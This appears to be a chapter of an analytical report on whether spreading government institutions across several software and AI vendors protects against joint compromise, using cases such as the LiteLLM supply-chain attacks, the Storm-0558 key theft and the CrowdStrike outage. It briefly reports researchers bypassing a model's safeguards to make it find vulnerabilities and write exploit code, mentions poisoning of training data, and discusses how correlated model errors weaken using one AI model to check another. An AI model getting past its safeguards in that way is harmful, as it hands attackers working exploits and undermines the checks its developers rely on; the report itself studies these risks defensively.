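PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of malicious versions of LiteLLM in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI staff blocked the files. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the files were available for only about 40 minutes. The longer period is more credible because PyPI normally handles about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute. At that rate, there would have been only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every one had been of a malicious version.

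Download counts are a bad guide to the number of institutions affected, because automated systems may install the same library many times a day. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected about 2,500 organisations, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK described this figure as reconstructed exposure that still needed independent verification, so it is more comparable to the 18,000 organisations exposed in the SolarWinds attack than to the 100 that the attackers then broke into.

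The second attack, in October, was possible because LiteLLM had accidentally published a file in May containing the master key to one of its internal tools. The company removed the file but did not revoke the key. An attacker later used the key to gain control of the project's code repositories and released another malicious version, which PyPI offered for about two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the cloud security company Wiz that it was downloaded 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could reach.

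*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this version stole credentials through a Python startup hook. This is code that runs whenever Python starts, so the theft could begin even if the program never used LiteLLM.

Using more AI vendors would not have protected these institutions. A machine that used LiteLLM to reach three vendors' models might well hold the keys for all three, and one malicious version of the library could steal them all. It would have helped if some of the institutions had used a different library, provided its makers did not also use Trivy. The attackers who exploited Trivy in March also published malicious versions of Telnyx, an otherwise unrelated package.

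Customers who controlled when they updated did better. LiteLLM's official packaged version, which specified the exact release of each component to install, never fetched the March files. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. It recommended that programmers ignore any release for its first few days, which would have been long enough to avoid both attacks. But the wait also delays security patches unless the customer makes an exception for them.

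### A stolen master credential: Microsoft Exchange Online

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the vendor's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that other services accept as proof of who the user is. The identity system signs the token with a secret key, and a service such as email checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can make a valid token in another person's name without knowing that person's password.

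In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated, and its members judged that the group was affiliated with the Chinese government. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes two failures at Microsoft that made the key so powerful:

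- The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so altogether in 2021 after the process caused a major outage.
- The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, the email service for businesses and governments accepted it too.

With both the key and the flaw, the group could open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". It opened accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

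As with SolarWinds, the number of victims depended on what the attackers wanted. Microsoft told the board that the group seemed to pick its targets selectively, weighing the information it could gain against the risk of detection. A plotter who cared less about being caught could have opened the email of every ministry that used the service on the same day. Email access would let a plotter read the government's plans and perhaps send orders in a minister's name, though it would not amount to control over an institution.

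The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June. It had paid for a premium log of who opened which mailbox, and its staff had written a rule to flag unusual access. Few if any of the other victims had bought that log. Once Microsoft understood what had happened, it cancelled the key for everyone. Almost immediately, it saw the group go back to phishing (tricking users into giving up their credentials). Centralisation had made the theft far worse, but it also let Microsoft protect every customer with one fix.

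Microsoft never found out how the key left its systems. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key when the company created it. It found no evidence of an insider and thought one unlikely. Theft by an insider would have had much the same outcome, because the email service had no way to identify who held the key.

An institution whose email ran on another vendor's service would have been safe from this key. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other large cloud vendors already had controls that could have blocked or detected such an attack. Google records most of the tokens it issues in a database and can reject one that is not there. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, so a thief could not use one customer's key against the others. A vendor can therefore limit a common-mode compromise through better design, without customers having to switch,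 although they have to trust the vendor to do it.

Using separate vendors also gives less protection when they share a login system. The board noted that the stolen key could have given access to some other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft to identify their users. A ministry might buy email from Microsoft and file storage from another company, but let staff log in to both with a Microsoft account. Depending on how the second company checked login tokens, a thief with the key might have been able to read the files as well.

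### A faulty update: CrowdStrike

The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. To keep up with new threats, the company sends files of detection rules to Falcon without changing the program itself.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch between one type of rule, which had 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read a 21st value. A rule sent on 19 July required one, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The company's checking tool had passed the rule because the tool was written for 21 values.

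CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts that at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but notes that many belonged to organisations running critical services. Market share across all computers would not have revealed this risk, because a product on one machine in a hundred can still be in a large share of a country's hospitals.

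Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet services for signs of ransomware attacks before the CrowdStrike outage. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), they report disruptions on 19 July at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data, or 34%. Of the 1,098 affected services they identified, 239 directly involved patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most of the outages they timed ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

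Scans from outside cannot prove that CrowdStrike caused each of these failures or show how well the wards coped, but the timing is persuasive. The researchers also monitored connections to hospitals' patient-record systems. Those connections failed 128 times on the day of the faulty update, compared with about six times a day over the previous fortnight.

The CrowdStrike incident shows how quickly one vendor's update can reach institutions that have little else in common. No attacker took part, and nobody gained control of a hospital. The incident also does not prove that an attacker with access to the rule files could have taken over 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike describes the files as configuration data rather than program code, and says that the error did not allow anyone to write to memory at will.

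Macs and Linux computers running Falcon did not crash, nor did machines protected by a competitor's product. If some hospitals had used one security vendor and some another, fewer would have failed at once, and patients could have gone to the ones that were still working.

To prevent another mass crash, CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines first and widens the release only if those machines keep working. It also lets customers decide when to accept the rules. These measures are a good defence against crashes, which are obvious within minutes. They would be much weaker against a back door like SUNBURST, which gave most customers no visible sign of trouble for months.

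### A withdrawal: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The two models that Anthropic switched off in June 2026 were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

The export-control order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from both models. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic cut off American users too because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic's other models remained available.

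The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the most likely authority as a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had often used this power on semiconductor sales to China, but never so broadly. Commentators wondered why it had singled out Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Pentagon.

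On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.

Nobody has published a count of the institutions that lost access. The harm was probably modest, because Anthropic had released both models only three days before the order and few customers could have come to depend on them. Most could go back to the Claude model they had used the previous week. Withdrawing a model that ministries had relied on in their daily work for two years would be far more disruptive.

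An institution with a second AI vendor would still have had a comparable model, since the order named only Anthropic's models. Using a second cloud host would not have helped, because customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost it too.

The protection is weaker for a foreign government that chooses two American vendors, because the same department in Washington could restrict both. According to Anthropic, several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities that prompted the order. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, but if it was right, the government could have made a similar case against Anthropic's competitors. A foreign ministry that wants to protect itself from this kind of withdrawal needs a vendor outside American jurisdiction, or a model whose weights it has already downloaded.

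## When different products fail independently

How much a second vendor protects against compromise depends on whether the two platforms fail independently, meaning that a compromise of one does not make a compromise of the other more likely. If two independent platforms each have a 10% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that both are compromised that year is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If every attack that compromises the first also compromises the second, the chance of losing both is 10%.

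### Five bodies at 10% a year

In the invented state with five institutions, the plotter needs control of any three. Suppose each platform has a 10% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The 10% is illustrative, not an estimate for any real product.

| Distribution of the five bodies | Chance of losing at least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five on one platform | 10% | 10% | 10% |
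| Two platforms, split 3 and 2 | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| Three platforms, split 2, 2 and 1 | 27.1% | 19% | 2.8% |
| Four platforms, split 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 34.4% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| Five platforms, one body each | 41% | 8.1% | 0.86% |

With a split of 2, 2 and 1, the plotter must break at least two of the three platforms. The chance that a particular pair falls while the third holds is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. The three possible pairs give 2.7%, and the chance that all three platforms fall brings the total to 2.8%. With five platforms, the plotter must break at least three. There are ten possible trios, and each has a chance of 0.1³ × 0.9² of being exactly the set that falls, which gives 0.81% in all. Adding the chance that four or five platforms fall brings the total to 0.86%.

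Diversity leaves the average loss unchanged in this example, at half a body a year in every row. It replaces a rare disaster with frequent smaller losses, which is better for a state that can survive a week without its central bank's computers and fears a plotter who needs to compromise three bodies.

Using different vendors makes things worse when a single breach is enough to do the damage. Suppose all five bodies hold the same list of secret informants, so a spy needs only one copy. If each product independently has a 10% chance of being breached, giving each body its own vendor raises the chance of losing the list from 10% to 41%. The sensible precaution in this case is to keep fewer copies.

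The 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed for computers suits a threshold of three when applied to bodies. But if any two bodies, such as the army and the police, would be enough, a split of 2, 2 and 1 still obeys the rule yet raises the plotter's chance from 10% to 19%, because compromising either of the larger platforms is sufficient. The limit therefore has to depend on the threshold, so that no platform serves as many bodies as the plotter needs. With a threshold of two, that means five vendors for five bodies, which lowers the chance only from 10% to 8.1%.

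### A cause that all the platforms share

These figures change a good deal if something can defeat all the platforms together. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of such an event, perhaps the discovery of a flaw in a component that every product contains. To keep each platform's total at 10%, the chance that it falls for reasons of its own must drop to about 8.2%. With five platforms, the chance of losing three or more bodies is then

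0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0048 = 0.0247

where 0.0048 is the chance that at least three of five independent platforms fall at 8.2% each. The plotter's chance has almost tripled, from 0.86% to about 2.5%, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of it. An auditor who examined each vendor separately would notice nothing, because every platform still has a 10% chance of compromise. The difference appears only in combination. Once one platform has fallen, the chance that a given other one falls in the same year is about 27%, not 10%.

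With three vendors split 2, 2 and 1, the plotter's chance is 3.9%. Using five vendors lowers it to 2.5%, but adding more cannot bring it below 2% while the shared cause remains. Removing the shared cause and staying with three vendors would lower it to 1.9%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Joint compromises of ministries are rare and often secret, so researchers cannot use them to test whether different products fail independently. They have better evidence about ordinary programming mistakes from N-version programming. In this technique, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on the same input, and the system accepts the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, Airbus had adopted two-version systems for wing controls, and the Swedish state railways had adopted them for signalling. The predictions of very high reliability were based on the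 assumption that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. All the students worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

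Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and each of these shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

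Some of these mistakes are understandable. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. That oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first version failed every test that the second failed.

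Supporters of the technique, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the programmers were students working casually, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that UCLA's newer programs were also small by industrial standards. Their best evidence was a NASA study that one of the critics had worked on. It used 20 versions written at four universities, with a method much closer to the one the critics recommended, and also found that the versions did not fail independently.

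The original authors noted that their programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, while real systems may have millions, and that they did not know whether other problems would give the same result. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) thought that minor changes in how programmers worked would do little to reduce correlated failures. But *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) cites later work in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures drastically reduced coincident failures.

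Diversity was still useful in the experiment, but it reduced failures by much less than expected from simply multiplying the failure rates. A single version failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, and three versions voting together failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, that figure would have been about one.

The same result has appeared in programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI agents that write and test software on their own. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the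 specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) reports a similar result from 224 problems and twelve models. Groups of three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. So if two vendors use the same AI model to write much of their code, their products may fail less independently than a buyer would expect from separate companies.

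These experiments used random inputs, whereas an attacker chooses them. The inputs that caused shared failures in 1986 made up about one test in 800. A radar station might seldom meet such an input, but an attacker who discovers one can send it every time. On the other hand, many programming mistakes are of no use to an attacker. A wrong answer about a circle, for example, gives nobody control of the computer. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), writing about diversity as a defence against deliberate attack, warned against generalising too freely between reliability research and security research. The experiments are good evidence that separate development does not guarantee independence, but a government cannot use them to estimate how often two particular vendors will be compromised together.

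Testing for longer would not settle that either. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must hardly ever fail. Similarly, a government that wants its chance of losing three bodies to be well under 1% a year would have to observe centuries of normal operation to check.

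### Why hard inputs defeat everyone

Two NASA researchers had already worked out why programmers who never communicate should still fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. They wrote θ(x) for the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If someone picks two programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the programs will meet, this gives

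chance that both fail = p² + σ²

where p is the average of θ, and therefore the chance that a single program fails, and σ² is its variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. Independence would give p² alone. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another a 60% chance. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time. Neither influences the other, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because tails on the first is weak evidence that the 60% condition applies.

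Seemingly harmless variation in the difficulty of inputs can matter a great deal when a system must be very reliable. In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, no programmer's version failed on nearly 99% of inputs, and a tenth of programmers' versions failed on the hardest, so a single program failed about twice in 10,000 runs. Making the majority wrong less than once in a billion runs would take five versions if they failed independently, but it took 17 with this pattern of difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the pattern because nobody had measured a real one, so the 17 illustrates how large the error from assuming independence can be and does not predict it for any particular product.

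They also found that adding versions can do harm. If more than half of all programmers would write code that fails on a given input, the majority of versions will probably fail on it, and adding versions makes that more likely.

The idea applies fairly well to vendors. Every maker of email software has to write code that opens attachments from strangers, and every maker of an operating system has to handle badly formed network traffic. These jobs are hard for all of them, so two companies can hire different people, share no code and still leave flaws in the same places, though an attacker may need a different exploit for each product.

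### Flaws that operating systems share

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, studied 11 server operating systems that institutions actually use. They took 2,270 vulnerabilities reported in these systems between 1994 and 2011 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. For each pair of systems, they counted the vulnerabilities that affected both. They also sorted the vulnerabilities by hand so that they could repeat the count for a stripped-down server that had no optional applications and that an attacker could reach only over the network.

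| Pair of operating systems | Relationship | Shared vulnerabilities | Shared on a stripped-down server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | Successive versions from one vendor | 265 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat | Two versions of Linux | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | Two descendants of BSD Unix | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | Different families | 10 | 3 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | Different families | 1 | 1 |
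| NetBSD and Ubuntu | Different families | 0 | 0 |

Whether two products fail independently depends more on common ancestry than on vendor. Debian and Red Hat come from different organisations, but nearly a third of Debian's 213 vulnerabilities also affected Red Hat. Debian and Windows 2003 shared only one vulnerability. A government that put the army on Debian and the police on Red Hat would get less protection from using two vendors than it might expect.

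Garcia and colleagues also checked whether past counts of shared vulnerabilities predicted later ones. Using only the reports from 2000 to 2009, they picked OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003 as the best combination of four, leaving out systems too new to have a long record. Over the next two years, only two vulnerabilities affected more than one of these systems, while Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 shared 229. This is the study's most encouraging result for vendor diversity, because the researchers chose the combination without using the data used to test it.

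Very few flaws affected many systems. On the stripped-down servers, only seven affected four or more. The most widespread affected six systems and was in the code that handles TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. It let an attacker interrupt service but not take control. Three of the others let an attacker take control, mainly of Solaris and the BSD systems.

The database lists vulnerabilities, not successful attacks, and Garcia and colleagues could not tell whether whoever reported a flaw in two systems had confirmed it in both. A shared flaw may also need a separate exploit for each system, in which case the count of shared flaws overstates the risk. But people look less hard for flaws in unpopular software, and some reports omit affected systems, so the count may also be too low. Garcia and colleagues cite a less reassuring analysis by Rajnovic, which found that 21% of 2,356 vulnerabilities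 published between 2000 and 2010 affected more than one vendor. That analysis used a much smaller database than theirs and covered all kinds of software, including applications that a careful administrator would remove from a server.

Products that share few flaws do not necessarily fail independently. Debian and Windows have little code in common, but an attacker who steals the password of someone who administers both can enter both.

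### Upstream dependencies

Products from different families may still share a component. In 2008 one vulnerability affected Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and two versions of Windows. Garcia and colleagues attribute it to BIND, a widely used program that looks up the numerical addresses behind internet names, and they conclude that it is unwise to run the same server software everywhere. Many products also share cryptography libraries, because few vendors write their own. Other shared dependencies are harder for the buyer to see, such as a tool that builds or scans the code, a data centre where two vendors rent space, or a company whose login system both accept.

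The number of vendors that share a component and the capture threshold both matter. Suppose again that each of the five bodies has its own platform, each platform has a 10% total chance of compromise, and a shared component has a 2% chance of compromising every platform that contains it.

| Platforms that contain the component | Chance of losing three or more bodies |
|---|---|
| None share it | 0.86% |
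| Two of the five | 1.2% |
| Three of the five | 2.6% |
| All five | 2.5% |

A component shared by two of the five platforms adds modest risk, because the plotter still has to break a third some other way. If three platforms share it, one flaw is enough, and it makes almost no difference whether the other two contain it as well. A government has to look for the components used in as many institutions as a plotter would need to compromise, but it does not have to rid its vendors of every shared component, which would be hopeless.

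That search is harder than reading the contracts. Few of LiteLLM's customers probably realized that they depended on the security scanner that attackers used to reach LiteLLM in March 2026. A vendor may also change its suppliers after a sale without the customer noticing.

Replacing a shared component with independent ones is worthwhile only if the replacements are nearly as good. A cryptography library that thousands of companies use gets more expert scrutiny than one a single vendor wrote to be different, and one patch fixes it for everyone. Suppose all five vendors replaced the shared component with their own, which removed the shared cause of failure but raised each platform's chance of compromise from 10% to 15%. The chance of losing at least three bodies would be 2.7%, slightly worse than before, and the chance of losing at least one would rise from 36% to 56%.

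### The price of the next attack

The calculations so far assume that each platform has a fixed probability of being compromised, but an attacker can choose targets and keep trying. Cowan's rough estimate that two different systems take about twice the effort of one therefore describes an outside attacker's position better than multiplying probabilities does, at least while the attacker has money and time left.

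Garcia and colleagues describe how diversity can use up the time an attacker has before a flaw is patched. If each of several servers runs a different system with no flaws in common, the attacker needs a new flaw for each, and the vendor may patch the first before the attacker has found the last. For example, if each flaw takes four months to find and stays open for six months after that, the attacker finds the third in month 12, two months after the first has closed. The delay helps less if the attacker breaks into each system as soon as possible and leaves a back door, as the SolarWinds intruders did, because a later patch may not remove the back door.

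Attackers also differ in ability, which is a shared cause of failure that can't be found in any list of components. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning about hard inputs applies equally well to strong attackers. In every row below, each of the five platforms still has a 10% chance of compromise in a year, but the rows differ in whether that 10% comes from many weak attempts or a few strong ones.

| Chance that a serious attacker appears in a year | Chance that this attacker breaks any given platform | Chance of losing three or more of five bodies |
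|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.86% |
| 40% | 25% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 12.5% | 80% | 11.8% |

Against an attacker who breaks each platform half the time, five vendors are no better than one, since the attacker has a 10% chance either way. Against a stronger attacker, five are slightly worse, for the same reason that extra versions of a program do harm on inputs that defeat most programmers. A state with one vendor might by luck have chosen the platform that the attacker cannot break, but a state with five is almost sure to lose a majority.

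This table assumes that the attacker tries all five platforms and that success against one does not affect the next attempt. Real attackers have limited staff, and each attempt risks discovery. Even so, the table shows why people who agree on the facts about shared code can disagree about vendor diversity. Some worry about criminals and worms (the first two rows), and others worry about a major intelligence service (the last two).

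### AI models that find flaws on every platform

In 2026, new attacks began to take less effort to develop. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's security researchers reported that the model could also exploit flaws in all of these products that their makers did not yet know about, when a user directed it to. The company had not trained the model specifically for security work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the ability came from its general training in coding, reasoning and acting on its own.

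One of the flaws was in OpenBSD and let an attacker crash any machine that answered ordinary network connections. Compare the Cloud's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview Found Critical Flaws* gives its age as 27 years, so it was present for most of the period that Garcia and colleagues studied. OpenBSD was part of their recommended combination, but their counts could not include this flaw because they cover only those that people had found by 2011. If AI models now find many of the rest, the number of flaws that different systems share could turn out higher or lower. Nobody has yet repeated the study with the new discoveries.

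Finding more flaws does not by itself make products more alike. A flaw in Windows and an unrelated one in OpenBSD still need two exploits. But if one model can find and exploit flaws in both, an attacker no longer needs a separate team of specialists for each, which was much of the expense of attacking a second platform. In the example with three flaws, if each search took two weeks instead of four months, the attacker would have all three within six weeks. Vendors would then have to close each flaw in under four weeks, rather than under eight months, to remove the first before the attacker found the third. Easier discovery moves more attackers towards the bottom rows of the table of attackers.

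Defenders can use the same models, and Anthropic gave some of them a head start. It set up Project Glasswing with a group that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, instead of releasing Mythos Preview to everyone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* describes the aim as patching the flaws before other laboratories released equally capable models without similar safeguards. The head start was short. Anthropic itself argued that other companies' models could find the flaws behind the June export order.

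Defenders have some advantages. A vendor can examine its code before releasing it, has source code that outsiders may lack, and can protect every customer with one correction. If vendors removed flaws faster than attackers found them, each platform's chance of compromise would fall. With five independent platforms, halving that chance from 10% to 5% would reduce the chance of losing at least three bodies from 0.86% to about 0.12%.

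After a defender finds a flaw, someone must write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and get customers to install it. An attacker who finds a flaw can skip these steps. When Anthropic published its findings, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. The effort had only just begun, and the company was withholding the details to keep them from attackers, but the figure suggests that fixing flaws had become slower than finding them.

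Defenders probably also benefit unevenly. The named members of Project Glasswing were mostly very large companies. A small vendor that a government chooses because it is different may have fewer engineers to deal with a sudden list of flaws. Suppose the fifth platform in the invented state has a 30% chance of compromise while the other four stay at 10%. The plotter's chance of capturing three bodies is then 1.8%, about twice what it would be with five equal vendors but still below the 2.8% for three platforms. The chance of losing at least one body rises to 54%.

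Making flaws easier to find helps an insider much less than an outsider, because an insider can push out a bad update without finding a flaw. Vendor diversity therefore keeps more of its value against a corrupt employee than against a well-equipped outsider, unless the employee also uses an AI model to attack the other vendors from outside.

If vendors all use the same model to find and fix flaws in their code, the flaws that remain may be more alike across their products. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studied how testing programs written by people makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. A model used by every vendor would remove the flaws it is good at finding from all their products and leave the ones it tends to miss. Each product would be safer than before, but an attacker with a different model might be able to use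 the flaws left in one product to work out where to look in the others.

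## Whether AI models from different companies share weaknesses

AI models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, and some inputs that get past one model's safeguards also get past another's. But a person who controls one company's servers does not automatically control another's. If the invented state gives its five bodies models from several vendors, it may be well protected against a corrupt employee at one vendor but much less protected against a mistake or trick that affects all the models.

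### What separately built models have in common

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives three possible reasons why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make similar forecasting errors. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the same public internet. Most then train the models further to give answers that people rate as helpful, which may lead different models into similar habits. Nearly all of the models also use the same basic design, the transformer.

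Changing vendor removes only part of the overlap between models. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) points out that a different vendor usually brings a different training procedure and perhaps a different ancestor, but typically much the same public data. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% contained vulnerabilities and that the models made broadly the same mistakes. Attackers could also exploit the shared data. Planting harmful material in web-scale training data is practical at modest cost, according to research that Ghanem cites, and several vendors may collect the same page.

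Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), creates a closer link. It is a cheap way to give a small model some of a large one's abilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*). Other developers have trained models from five companies on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude. A ministry that compares a Qwen product with a Llama product may therefore be comparing two students of the same teacher, and it could not tell this from the products' names.

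### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions and ran a smaller test on job applications. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

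After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often on their wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often, even when the others came from different companies.

A Google model and one from the company Writer stood out for choosing the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the total. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

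This measure covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it does not show how often they fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took account of accuracy in a different way. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, a simple score for the excess is

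(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined this score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including how confident each model was.

In one study, researchers sorted 130 AI models into five bands by accuracy and measured how similar their mistakes were. Within each band they compared only models from different developers, so that distillation within one company would not distort the result. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. In a preliminary look at the causes, the researchers found that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They also thought that an alternative to the transformer might not be enough to restore diversity.

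Vendor mattered even less in a study of trading. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented market situations. They subtracted the part of each model's trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. The general ability of a pair of models strongly predicted how similarly they behaved. Whether the two came from the same company had no statistically significant effect.

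That is weak evidence that vendor makes no difference. Seven models form only 21 pairs, with each model in six of them, and Kim and colleagues did find a vendor effect with far more models. The trading study also measured similar behaviour, which need not be a mistake. But its results show how quickly the benefit of adding models can run out. The leftover part of a single model's trades had a variance of 0.021. Averaging the trades of more models could not bring this below 0.010, and by the study's formula two models already achieve half of the possible reduction.

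### Using one model to check another

Shared mistakes matter most when an institution relies on a second model to catch the first one's errors. If both accept the same false claim, nobody gets a warning. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often this happened among 15 open models from five families. It used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

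Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula for this share explains why the change was so small:

chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both accept one from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

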